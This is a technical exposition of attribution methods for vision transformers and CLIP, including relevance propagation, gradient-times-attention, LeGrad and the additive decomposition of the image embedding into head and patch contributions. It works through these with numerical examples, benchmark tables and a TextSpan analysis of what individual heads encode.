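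Residual connections needed special treatment because the basic rule soon produces enormous numbers there. Suppose a token's vector holds 1,000 at some coordinate and the block's update adds −999, so the sum is 1. The basic rule splits a relevance of 1 into 1,000 and −999, which conserves the total but makes each share far larger than the original relevance. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches in proportion to the absolute size of their totals, so each branch in this example gets about 0.5. The same rescaling gives each factor in an attention product half the relevance, which removes the doubling there. It also gives the −999 branch a positive share, because the rescaled totals can never be negative.

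The method then uses only the relevances that arrive at the attention weights. In each layer it multiplies them by the gradients, clamps negative products, averages over the heads and adds the identity:

$$\bar A^{l} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{l}_{h}}\odot R^{l}_{h}\right)^{+}$$

Here $R^{l}_{h}$ is the relevance of head $h$'s attention weights. Multiplying these matrices across the layers, as in rollout, gives the final map. This last step doesn't conserve relevance, though the rest of the procedure is designed to. Achtibat and colleagues object that the product of gradient and relevance approximates a squared relevance, which is no longer a share of any total.

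Chefer and colleagues later replaced $R^{l}_{h}$ with the attention weights, which worked about as well on self-attention models and did not require a custom implementation of every layer. LRP was also slower. On ViT-B/16, *LeGrad* reports 4 images per second for LRP and 21 for the gradient-times-attention rule.

The implementation objection has become much weaker since then. Ali and colleagues point out that nobody has to code their rules explicitly, because an ordinary gradient computation that treats certain terms as constants gives the same result. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that automatic differentiation software already records.

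### How AttnLRP restores the total

Ali and colleagues' method, known as conservative propagation or CP-LRP, restores conservation by holding the attention weights fixed. Attention then becomes linear in the values, and all the relevance flows through them. The method also fixes the scaling factor in layer normalization. In the example above, dividing by a fixed standard deviation of 1 makes the first output a sum of 1.5 from the first input and −0.5 from the second.

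A map made this way accounts for what the model took from each patch, given where it looked, but it can't explain why it looked there. AttnLRP keeps the identity treatment of layer normalization but divides the relevance of an attention product equally between the weight and the value. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys:

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

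where $x_i$ is an input to the softmax and $s_i$ the corresponding attention weight. For inputs of 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If these weights carry relevances of 0.15 and −0.05, the first input gets 0.15 − 0.73 × 0.10, or about 0.077, and the second gets zero. The remaining 0.023 goes to an implicit bias. Because an input of zero always gets zero, the next division is safe.

Achtibat and colleagues tested both methods on ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet, using 3,200 images. They ran positive and negative perturbation tests and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better, and a random map scores about zero.

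| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule in linear layers | 2.53 |
| Gradient-times-attention rule | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

The original CP-LRP conserves relevance but did no better than the gradient-times-attention rule, so conservation alone did not improve the map. Nearly all the improvement came from the γ-rule, which strengthens the positive contributions when a unit's output is positive. If the dog contributes 0.6 and the grass −0.2 to a unit with relevance 0.4, then with γ = 1 the dog gets (0.6 + 0.6)/(0.4 + 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.48 and the grass gets −0.08. The total is still 0.4, but the evidence against the text shrinks from −0.2 to −0.08, and it approaches zero as γ grows.

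Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule because gradients in deep vision transformers are noisy. γ needs tuning for each model and dataset, so a setting that works for an ImageNet classifier may not suit CLIP. For ordinary vision transformers, they recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters. AttnLRP's extra rules have stronger support in language models. On Mixtral 8x7b, the token AttnLRP ranked as most relevant fell within the annotated answer in 96% of cases, against 50% for CP-LRP.

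Many different maps can satisfy conservation. For example, a map that gave each of the 196 patches an equal share of the score would satisfy it without showing which patches affected the score.

### Applying LRP to a cosine

CLIP adds a final normalization when it computes the cosine score. Lengthening the image embedding doesn't change the cosine, so the products of the embedding's coordinates and their gradients sum to zero, as in layer normalization. For example, a unit-length image embedding of (0.8, 0.6) and a text embedding of (0, 1) have a score of 0.6. Multiplying each image coordinate by its gradient gives −0.384 and 0.384. If LRP treats the image embedding's length as a constant, the coordinates instead receive relevances of 0 and 0.6, which sum to the score.

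Both answers make sense. The text embedding is zero in the first coordinate, so that coordinate adds nothing to the inner product, but enlarging it in the image embedding would turn that embedding away from the text and lower the cosine. Only the version that holds the embedding's length fixed gives a map that sums to CLIP's score.

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) uses the true gradient. Dreyer and several of hisoauthors also worked on AttnLRP, but for CLIP they multiplied activations by gradients instead of using LRP rules. To find which concepts in the class token's final state raise the score, they attributed the score to the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions that are easier to interpret) rather than to patches. The cosine's normalization adds a correction term to their formula, which lowers a feature's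 attribution when the feature points along the image embedding and the score is already high.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to CLIP's image-text similarity. It sorts the operations of vision transformers into linear maps, products, normalizations or gates, and rearrangements, and gives each type one rule that conserves relevance. It uses CP-LRP's rule for attention and needs no additional rule for CLIP.

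Most of this work concerns transformers that, unlike CLIP's, reduce the image's resolution in stages. On five such networks, a naive extension of AttnLRP produced relevance that either collapsed to exactly zero or grew several times over. The maps still localized objects well, which is possible because a map that sums to zero still has a brightest point. The same problem can occur in CLIP. Anyone who forgets to hold the embedding's length constant will get a total relevance of zero at the first step and may see nothing wrong in the heatmap.

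An LRP variant called BiLRP could in principle link words to patches in CLIP, which the gradient-times-attention rule can't do. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), BiLRP runs LRP separately for every coordinate of both embeddings and multiplies the two resulting matrices, which gives a value for each pair of input features. Researchers developed it for pairs of images and later used it on pairs of texts, with the same type of encoder on both sides. CLIP's two encoders differ, but the multiplication only requires that they output embeddings in the same space, which they do. For ViT-B/16, BiLRP would take 512 backward passes through each encoder.

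### Correcting the gradient instead

LibraGrad applies the idea of treating some terms as constants to gradient methods in general. Mehri and colleagues leave the model's forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, they block the gradient through the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalization, as CP-LRP does. They also block it through the gate in activations such as GELU, which multiply an input by a smooth function of that input (the gate). *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP implementations for transformers left these activations out.

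Correcting for the activations made little difference. On EVA2-S, a vision transformer for ImageNet, the fully corrected method scored 71.7 in a deletion test where higher is better. It scored 71.6 without the correction for activations, 65.2 without the one for attention, 49.9 without the one for layer normalization, and 48.0 with no corrections.

Any method that uses gradients can adopt the corrected gradients. With them, the deletion score of the gradient-times-attention rule rose from 51.0 to 58.1 on CLIP-H, a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned to classify ImageNet. The maps in this test therefore explain a class score and involve no text. For text prompts, Mehri and colleagues show only example pictures, from another CLIP model.

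Mehri and colleagues also measured the gap between each map's total and the model's output on 100 images. On CLIP-H, the average gap was 15.4 for CP-LRP, 2.9 for AttnLRP, 1.3 for plain input times gradient and 0.0 for corrected FullGrad, which adds the biases' shares to the map. The small gap for input times gradient is weak evidence that its map adds up to the output, because a map that sums to roughly zero has a gap about the size of the output, which may be small. FullGrad+, the corrected method they favor in their other tests, adds up maps from all the layers, and its total no longer equals the output.

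### LeGrad's separate score for each layer

LeGrad computes a new score at every layer and measures how that score responds to the attention in the same layer, rather than sending CLIP's score back through the network.

At layer $l$, it averages all 197 token vectors, the class token's included, and takes the inner product of this average with the text embedding. (In ViT-B/16 the average also has to pass through the projection into the joint space.) It then differentiates this score $s^l$ with respect to every attention weight in layer $l$, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages over the heads $h$ and over the tokens $i$ that do the attending:

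$$E^{l}_{j} = \frac{1}{197\,H}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial s^{l}}{\partial A^{l}_{h,ij}}\right)^{+}, \qquad E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}E^{l}_{j}$$

LeGrad averages over the layers, drops the class token's entry, and rescales the map to the range 0 to 1. Because it adds layers rather than multiplying them, a change of units scales every layer equally and can't change the ranking of patches. It is also faster, processing 96 images per second on ViT-B/16.

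LeGrad's formula does not include the attention weights. In the earlier example with two heads, the gradients were 0.5 and 0.1 for the dog and −0.5 and 0.2 for the grass. Clamping and averaging them gives 0.30 for the dog and 0.10 for the grass. If head 1's attention to the dog had been zero and the gradients had stayed the same, the gradient-times-attention rule would have lowered the dog's value from 0.16 to 0.01. LeGrad's value would still be 0.30, because the gradient reflects whether attending to the dog would raise the score, even if the head did not attend to it.

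*LeGrad* uses attention gradients without multiplying them by the attention weights. It argues that attention in large vision transformers often concentrates on a few background patches, which then show up as bright spots in any map that multiplies by the weights. These patches respond much the same to every prompt, so their gradients are small.

A more serious doubt is whether LeGrad differentiates the right score. CLIP computes its score from only the class token after the last layer, but LeGrad averages 197 tokens, 196 of which are patches. In the last layer, LeGrad therefore gives most of its weight to attention between patches, which cannot affect CLIP's score. In earlier layers this attention can affect the score, because the class token may attend to those patches later. But LeGrad compares the tokens from these layers directly with the text, ignoring what the remaining layers do to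 them.

*LeGrad* also varied the number of layers used on OpenCLIP models (open reproductions of CLIP). Under negative perturbation, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while larger models improved with more. For locating objects, additional layers helped every model up to a plateau. SigLIP, a related model, has no class token and instead pools the patches with a final attention layer. LeGrad applies this pooling layer to the tokens of each earlier layer and uses its attention weights.

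The methods compare as follows. "Fine-tuned encoder" means a CLIP image encoder retrained as an ImageNet classifier.

| Method | Gradients needed | Layers used | Negative evidence | Sums to the score? | Tested on CLIP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-attention rule | Score by attention weights | Last one or all | Set to zero in each head | No | Public code, no experiments in the original paper |
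| LRP-based method of 2021 | The same, plus an LRP pass | All | Dropped in linear layers, then clamped | No | Not in the original paper |
| CP-LRP | One pass with terms held constant | All | Kept | Apart from biases | Fine-tuned encoder |
| AttnLRP | One modified backward pass | All | Kept, but weakened by the γ-rule | Apart from biases, including the softmax's | Fine-tuned encoder |
| HiLRP | One modified backward pass | All | Dropped where resolution falls | By design | Similarity score |
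| LibraGrad with FullGrad | One pass with terms held constant | All | Kept | Yes, counting biases | Fine-tuned encoder; pictures only for text prompts |
| LeGrad | Each layer's own score by its attention weights | All or the last several | Set to zero for each head and token | No | OpenCLIP and SigLIP, with text prompts |

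## Writing the image embedding as a sum over layers, heads and patches

Attention-relevance methods and LRP work backward from the score, so they need a rule for every place where the network multiplies two quantities or normalizes a vector. An additive decomposition starts from a sum the network already computes: the class token's starting vector plus its 24 updates. Gandelsman and colleagues split this sum by head and token and follow it through to the image embedding. Each patch then has its own vector in the joint space, which can be compared with a text by taking an inner product.

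### Splitting the class token's vector

Let $a^{l}$ be the update that the attention block of layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $m^{l}$ the update from the MLP. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives

$$z_{\text{cls}}^{12} = z_{\text{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} a^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m^{l}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes language models in the same way, with blocks adding their results to a residual stream that computes nothing itself. The paper develops the framework on small transformers without MLPs, but this sum holds for any transformer with residual connections. In CLIP, the starting vector $z_{\text{cls}}^{0}$ is the same for every image, so all the information about a particular image is in the other 24 terms.

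The attention terms split further. Transformer code usually stacks the outputs of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix, which appears to blend the heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut the output matrix into a block for each head. Each head then multiplies its own output by its own block, and adding up the products gives the same result as before. A head's output is in turn a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each token. Combining a head's value matrix with its block of the output matrix gives the value-to-output matrix $W_{VO}$, and the attention update becomes

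$$a^{l} = \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{i=0}^{196} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l}$$

where $z_i^{l}$ is the normalized vector of token $i$ at the entrance to layer $l$. Once the attention weights are known, this step involves no approximation.

An attention map shows only the weights in this formula. A head can put a large weight on a patch and still add almost nothing, because $W_{VO}$ may turn that patch's vector into a very short one.

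*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) measured how much of a token's new vector in BERT-base, a language model, comes from other tokens rather than the token itself. The average share from other tokens was 97.1% going by attention weights alone, and 48.6% under rollout's convention of mixing attention and identity in equal parts. It was only 18.8% when the calculation used the lengths of the actual vectors and included the residual connection and normalization. BERT is a different model from CLIP and normalizes at a different point in each layer, but the result is still a good reason to add up vectors instead of weights.

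The last step multiplies everything by the projection matrix $P$. Leaving the final normalization aside for the moment,

$$e = P z_{\text{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{l} P m^{l} + \sum_{l,h,i} c_i^{l,h}, \qquad c_i^{l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l}$$

The vector $c_i^{l,h}$ is the contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ in layer $l$. ViT-B/16 produces 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 of these vectors per image, each with 512 coordinates. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses the same decomposition to audit a ViT-L/14 model with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer, and 256 patches plus a class token, which gives 98,688 contributions per image.

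The decomposition is simpler for CLIP's ResNets, which end in a single attention layer that pools the grid of image features and outputs only the class token. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) therefore writes the embedding as a sum over that layer's heads and positions. It can also divide each contribution among the neurons that feed the layer, because each neuron corresponds to one row of the value-to-output matrix.

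### Vectors for heads and patches, and the map

Nobody can look through 28,368 vectors, so the useful quantities are partial sums. Adding up the contributions of all tokens in one head gives a vector for that head. Adding up the contributions of one token over all heads and layers gives a vector for that token:

$$c^{l,h}_{\text{head}} = \sum_{i=0}^{196} c_i^{l,h}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} c_i^{l,h}$$

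Both kinds of vector lie in the joint space, so one can compare either with a text embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues use the head vectors to find out what individual heads specialize in. The patch vectors give the decomposition map, whose value at patch $i$ is

$$D_i = \hat t \cdot c_i$$

A positive value means that the patch moved the image embedding toward the text, and a negative value means that it moved the embedding away. (The final normalization complicates the meaning of zero, as explained below.)

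The contributions do not depend on the text, so a program can store them after one forward pass. Drawing a map from them for any caption then takes one inner product per patch, whereas a relevance map requires a new backward pass for each caption.

Because the map is linear in the text embedding, maps for different captions can also be subtracted from one another. For captions $t_1$ and $t_2$,

$$\hat t_1\cdot c_i - \hat t_2\cdot c_i = (\hat t_1 - \hat t_2)\cdot c_i$$

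The difference between the two captions' maps shows which patches make the image more similar to one caption than to the other. Gandelsman and colleagues show examples in which the highlighted areas match what one caption mentions and the other leaves out. A patch that raises both captions' scores equally is bright in both maps but zero in the difference.

Their segmentation test uses a similar subtraction. To remove bias terms, they subtract the average of the maps for all the ImageNet classes from the map for the correct class. By the same algebra, the result is the map for the difference between the class embedding and the average class embedding. It therefore shows where the image supports this class more than the average class, and a patch can rank differently in it than in the map for the caption alone. Their segmentation scores are for this corrected map.

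*TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the same contributions but sums them only over the heads within each layer, so each patch has one vector per layer. It treats these vectors as local image features that can be matched with text.

### What the final normalization does to the sum

Before the projection, CLIP normalizes the class token's vector:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. Because $\sigma$ depends on all the updates together, normalizing each update separately and adding the results would not give the normalized sum.

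Gandelsman and colleagues take $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the forward pass and treat them as constants. The factor $\gamma/\sigma$ is then a fixed multiplier for each coordinate, which they absorb into the projection matrix, so that

$$\tilde P = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma/\sigma)$$

replaces $P$ in the formula for a contribution. What remains is a constant vector, $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$, and they split its projection equally among all the contributions. According to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studies a transformer trained on the board game Othello, researchers widely use a fixed standard deviation to credit a model's output to single components.

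The contributions still add up exactly to the image embedding, because $\sigma$ has the value that the network used. But a patch's contribution is only an estimate of the effect of removing that patch. Without the patch's updates, $\sigma$ would be different, and the normalization would rescale all the other terms.

The equal split is a matter of convention. Kobayashi and colleagues divide the mean differently. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so they subtract each term's own mean from that term:

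$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j y_j\Big) = \sum_j \gamma\odot\frac{y_j-\mu(y_j)}{\sigma} + \beta$$

This leaves only $\beta$ unassigned to any component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the same operation as a single matrix, which shows that subtracting the mean is linear and that only $\sigma$ has to be held constant. *DecompX* (2023), a method for language models, also divides $\beta$ among the tokens.

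A small example shows that the choice matters. Suppose the class token's vector has two coordinates and is the sum of (3, 0) from one patch and (0, 1) from another. The total, (3, 1), has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so normalization with $\gamma$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0 turns it into (1, −1).

| | First patch | Second patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the constant | (2, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |
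| Each patch loses its own mean | (1.5, −1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) |

Both rows add up to the right answer. If we skip the projection and use a text that points along (1, 1), every image has an inner product of zero with the text, because the coordinates of a normalized vector sum to zero here. The equal split still assigns 2 − 1 = 1 to the first patch and −1 to the second, while the other convention assigns zero to both. Assigning zero seems better, because neither patch can affect this score.

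The equal split gives every patch the same share of the constant, which shifts the whole decomposition map up or down. The order of the patches stays the same, but which of them are positive can change. A color scale with red for positive patches and blue for negative ones therefore depends partly on the convention. Subtracting each patch's own mean can also change the order.

Biases inside the attention blocks raise the same question on a smaller scale. Kobayashi and colleagues include the bias of the value vectors in each token's term, scaled by the token's attention weight. Since the weights sum to one, the total contains the bias exactly once. A bias that the block adds after combining its heads doesn't belong to any token.

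The cosine needs one more constant, the length of the image embedding. Dividing all the terms by the length that CLIP computed for this image gives

$$s = \frac{1}{\|e\|}\Big(\underbrace{\hat t\cdot \tilde P z^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_l \hat t\cdot \tilde P m^l}_{\text{starting vector and MLPs}} + \underbrace{\hat t\cdot c_0}_{\text{class token to itself}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{196} D_i}_{\text{patches}}\Big)$$

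The map shows only the last of these sums. The starting vector and the MLPs have no position in the image, and neither does $c_0$, which is what the class token takes from its own earlier state. Gandelsman and colleagues omit the starting vector and the MLPs when they write the embedding as a sum over tokens, and they draw the map for the patches alone. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the omitted terms matter.

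### Which terms the classification depends on

To find out, they used mean ablation, replacing a component's direct effect with its average over the ImageNet validation images and measuring how far zero-shot accuracy fell. They tested three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs, not OpenAI's original weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No ablation | All MLPs | Class token to itself | Both |
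|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on ViT-B/16 and by less than 2 points on the larger models. Replacing only the class token's contribution to itself lowers it by about one point, but once the MLP terms have been replaced, doing so barely changes the accuracy of ViT-H/14 and slightly improves that of ViT-B/16. Most of the information that separates the 1,000 classes must therefore come from the patches, through attention.

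The attention terms differ greatly in how much they affect accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the direct effects of the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, and then it fell sharply. In another experiment on ViT-L/14, they ablated the MLPs and all attention layers before the last four, which left 64 of the model's 384 heads, and reduced the output of each remaining head to 60 directions. The model still classified 72.77% of the images correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

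These ablations changed only what a component adds directly to the final sum. The later blocks still received the original output of every MLP and every early attention layer, so the experiment does not show that CLIP could work without its MLPs. The early layers also contribute indirectly, by building the patch vectors that the late heads use. Neither the ablations nor the decomposition map captures this indirect effect.

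Replacing a term with its average also leaves its constant part in place. Suppose an MLP adds the same vector to every image embedding, and this vector always raises the score for "a dog" by 0.05. Its average is the same vector, so the ablation leaves accuracy unchanged. But if the dog caption scores 0.25 on some photograph, a fifth of that score comes from the MLP. Small accuracy losses are good evidence that the MLP terms do little to separate ImageNet classes, but much weaker evidence that the patches account for nearly all of one particular score. For the same reason, a difference between two maps is better supported than a single map.

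Contributions can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and MLP neurons in language models remove information by adding the negative of what an earlier block wrote. If CLIP has such components, a decomposition will contain two large terms of opposite sign whose sum is close to zero, and showing only one of them would be misleading. The decomposition map sums over all heads and layers, so the two terms cancel if they belong to the same patch.

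### Why gradient times attention gives the same quantity in the last layer

In the last layer, the decomposition and the gradient-times-attention rule calculate nearly the same thing, even though the decomposition uses no gradients and the rule uses no value vectors. The derivation here combines the two methods' formulas and is not taken from either paper.

Take the attention weight $\alpha_i^{h}$ of the class token on token $i$ in the last layer. Hold the final normalization and the length of the embedding fixed, and ignore the last MLP's response to a change in attention. The score then depends on this weight through a single term of the sum:

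$$s = \frac{1}{\|e\|}\,\hat t\cdot \tilde P\,\alpha_i^{h}\,W_{VO}^{h}\,z_i + \text{terms without } \alpha_i^{h}$$

Differentiating leaves everything except the weight:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i^{h}} = \frac{1}{\|e\|}\,\hat t\cdot \tilde P\,W_{VO}^{h}\,z_i$$

The right-hand side takes the vector that head $h$ would pass on from token $i$ at full weight, projects it into the joint space and compares it with the text. The gradient thus supplies exactly the information about content that the attention weight lacks. Multiplying by the weight gives

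$$\alpha_i^{h}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i^{h}} = \frac{\hat t\cdot c_i^{h}}{\|e\|}$$

which is the contribution's share of the score, before it receives any part of the normalization constant.

Under the assumptions above, the score is a linear function of the weight, so if the other weights stay fixed, this product is exactly the link's effect. In the Taylor argument for the gradient-times-attention rule, it was only a rough estimate.

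Ordinary gradient code does not make these assumptions, so its products differ from the contributions in three ways. The first difference comes from the cosine, whose true gradient points along $\hat t - s\,\hat e$ instead of $\hat t$. If the score is 0.23 and a patch supplies 0.01 of it along with 2% of the embedding's length, the true gradient gives the patch 0.01 − 0.23 × 0.02 = 0.0054, a little over half of its contribution. The final normalization has a similar effect, because a change in attention also changes $\sigma$. The third difference comes from the last MLP, which takes the updated class token as input. The ablations suggest that the MLP's effect is modest for classification, but they did not test gradients.

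Differentiating through the mean while holding $\sigma$ fixed gives the version of Kobayashi and colleagues, in which each term has its own mean subtracted. Holding the mean fixed as well gives the version of Gandelsman and colleagues, apart from the equal share of the constant in each term.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, prove a closely related equality, that the gradient with respect to an attention weight equals the inner product of the token's value vector with the gradient at the attention layer's output. They use it to argue that Grad-ECLIP, which weights value vectors by gradients, is a disguised form of attention-based explanation. Both versions gave the same results on 1,000 ImageNet images, apart from minor numerical differences.

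Grad-ECLIP starts from a decomposition similar to the one above. Zhao and colleagues treat the final normalization and projection as linear and write the score as an approximate sum over attention layers, without terms for the MLPs. In the last layer, this gives gradient times attention times value for each patch. They apply the ReLU after summing over all the channels of a value vector, so positive and negative evidence at the same patch can cancel before the ReLU removes negative values.

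They then depart from the contributions by merging the layer's heads into one, with a single softmax over all the channels, and by replacing the softmax weights with looser ones. Cui and Fan object that merging the heads produces a different model. In their example with two images and two captions, the original CLIP gave the correct pairs scores of 29.10 and 35.06. The merged model gave them 17.55 and 17.50, and it raised the score of one mismatched pair from 16.26 to 22.53, above both correct pairs.

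Cui and Fan say they wrote the paper because reviewers kept asking them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP. Two images are a small sample, though they report more cases in an appendix. The objection is still sound, because an explanation of the merged model need not explain CLIP. But it does not affect the equality, which holds in each head separately and needs no merging.

The equality does not hold below the last layer. Changing the class token's attention in layer 11 affects the score both directly and through layer 12. The gradient includes both effects, but the contribution includes only the direct one. Attention between two patches has no direct effect, so its contribution is zero, but its gradient usually isn't.

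The relation between a relevance map and the decomposition therefore depends on the map's starting layer. A map from the last layer alone, which is Towhee's default, approximates that layer's share of the decomposition map, with the negative products removed. It omits three of the last four attention layers, where the direct effects are concentrated. A map that accumulates relevance over all layers includes routes from patch to patch that the decomposition map does not contain.

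### The dog and the grass, with nothing set to zero

The earlier example had an image with two patches, the caption "a dog" and a last layer with two heads. We can now read its products of gradient and attention as contributions to the score, if we hold the normalizations fixed and leave out the last MLP.

| | Dog | Grass | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Head 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
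| Patch's total | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Summing down the columns gives the decomposition map for this layer, 0.32 for the dog and 0.04 for the grass. Summing along the rows shows that head 1 added 0.20 to the score and head 2 added 0.16. Both sets of sums total 0.36. The rest of the score comes from the starting vector, the earlier layers and the MLPs.

The gradient-times-attention rule gives 0.16 and 0.07 for the same patches, because it sets head 1's −0.10 to zero and averages over the heads. The dog therefore counts a little more than twice as much as the grass in the relevance map, compared with eight times as much in the decomposition map.

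Drawing a map for another caption requires the contributions as vectors. Suppose the joint space has two dimensions, with "a dog" along the first axis and "grass" along the second, and the image embedding has length 1. (Real text embeddings are not exactly perpendicular.) The first coordinates below come from the table, and the second coordinates are new.

| | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (0.30, −0.06) | (−0.10, 0.06) |
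| Head 2 | (0.02, 0.04) | (0.14, 0.28) |
| Patch vector | (0.32, −0.02) | (0.04, 0.34) |

The map for "grass" is the second coordinate of each patch vector, −0.02 for the dog patch and 0.34 for the grass patch. Subtracting it from the map for "a dog" gives 0.34 and −0.30, so the dog patch favors "a dog" about as strongly as the grass patch favors "grass". Head 2's vectors show that its contribution from the grass patch, which it gave a weight of 0.7, was mostly evidence for "grass", although that weight looked like a distraction for the caption "a dog".

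The decomposition adds the contributions from earlier layers. Suppose the class token had already received 0.03 from the dog patch and 0.05 from the grass patch in the layer before, measured as contributions to the score for the caption "a dog". The map over both layers is then 0.35 for the dog and 0.09 for the grass. Multiplying the score by 10 changes these values to 3.5 and 0.9, so the dog stays ahead by the same ratio. The same change of units reversed the order of the patches in the relevance map over two layers.

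The decomposition also omits the grass's indirect contribution through the dog token, which raised the grass from 0.07 to 0.15 in that relevance map. It assigns the full 0.32 to the square where the dog token started, even if some of what head 1 read from that token came from the grass.

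## What individual attention heads contribute

A decomposition map sums each patch's contributions over all the heads. Summing over the patches instead gives one vector per head. In the example with the dog and the grass, head 1 added 0.20 to the score for "a dog" and head 2 added 0.16, but those numbers describe only one image and one caption. Finding out what a head usually contributes requires collecting its vectors for many images and comparing them with many texts. Gandelsman and colleagues do this with an algorithm called TextSpan and conclude that some heads specialize in one property of an image, such as its colors or its geographic location.

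### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan needs a set of images and a pool of short descriptions. For one head, it stacks the head's vectors for all the images, $c_1,\dots,c_K$, as the rows of a matrix. It then looks for a small set $T$ of descriptions that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among the rows:

$$V(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mathrm{Proj}_T(c_k-\bar c)\big\|^2$$

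Here $\bar c$ is the head's average vector, and $\mathrm{Proj}_T$ keeps only the part of a vector that the text embeddings in $T$ can express. Principal component analysis solves a similar problem with a free choice of directions. TextSpan can only use directions that belong to a description in the pool, and no formula gives the best set, so it searches greedily. It first projects all the text embeddings onto the space of the head's outputs, and then proceeds as follows:

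1. Compute the inner product of every description with every row, and pick the description whose inner products vary most across the images.
2. Remove that description's direction from all the rows and from all the other descriptions.
3. Repeat with what is left until the set has the desired size.

Suppose a head's vectors for four images, with the average subtracted, are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool has three descriptions.

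| Description | Embedding | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 9 | picked |
| "crimson" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | 0.36 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

TextSpan picks "red" first. Removing the first axis leaves (0, 0.6) of "crimson", so TextSpan picks "round" second, although "crimson" started with a far larger variance. Without the removal, near-synonyms of the first label could fill the list.

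In the example, two images lie at +3 along "red" and two at −3, so this head moves some images toward "red" and others away from it. The label therefore names an axis along which the head's output varies, and the head need not respond only to red things. Labels from later rounds are harder to interpret because each stands for what remains of a description after removing what it shares with the earlier labels.

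### Heads with a clear role and heads without one

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, where the direct effects are concentrated, to find up to 60 descriptions for each head. The head names below give the layer, counted from 0, and then the head.

| Head | Role | Some of its first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | Colors | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
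| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| L22H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| L21H11 | Places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |

Several heads can share a role. L21H9 and L22H10 also have mostly colors at the top of their lists.

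Many other heads have no single role. The descriptions listed for L21H7 include a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, "Picture taken in Rwanda" and a pen. Those for L20H0 include Hungary, New England and the English countryside, along with "Playful siblings" and "Futuristic technological concept". Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack descriptions of the property, or several heads may have a clear role only when taken together.

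A single head can also be used to compare two images without any text, by taking the inner product of its vectors for them. For one photograph, a color head retrieved other images with black-and-white objects, and a counting head retrieved images with two objects. These examples match the heads' labels, but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the labels fit.

### Maps for a single head

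Separating the contributions by head and patch gives a heatmap for each head, whose value at patch $i$ is $\hat t\cdot c_i^{l,h}$. In the example with two heads, head 2's map for "grass" is 0.04 at the dog patch and 0.28 at the grass patch, while head 1's is −0.06 at the dog patch and 0.06 at the grass patch. Almost all the evidence for "grass" in that layer comes from the grass patch through head 2.

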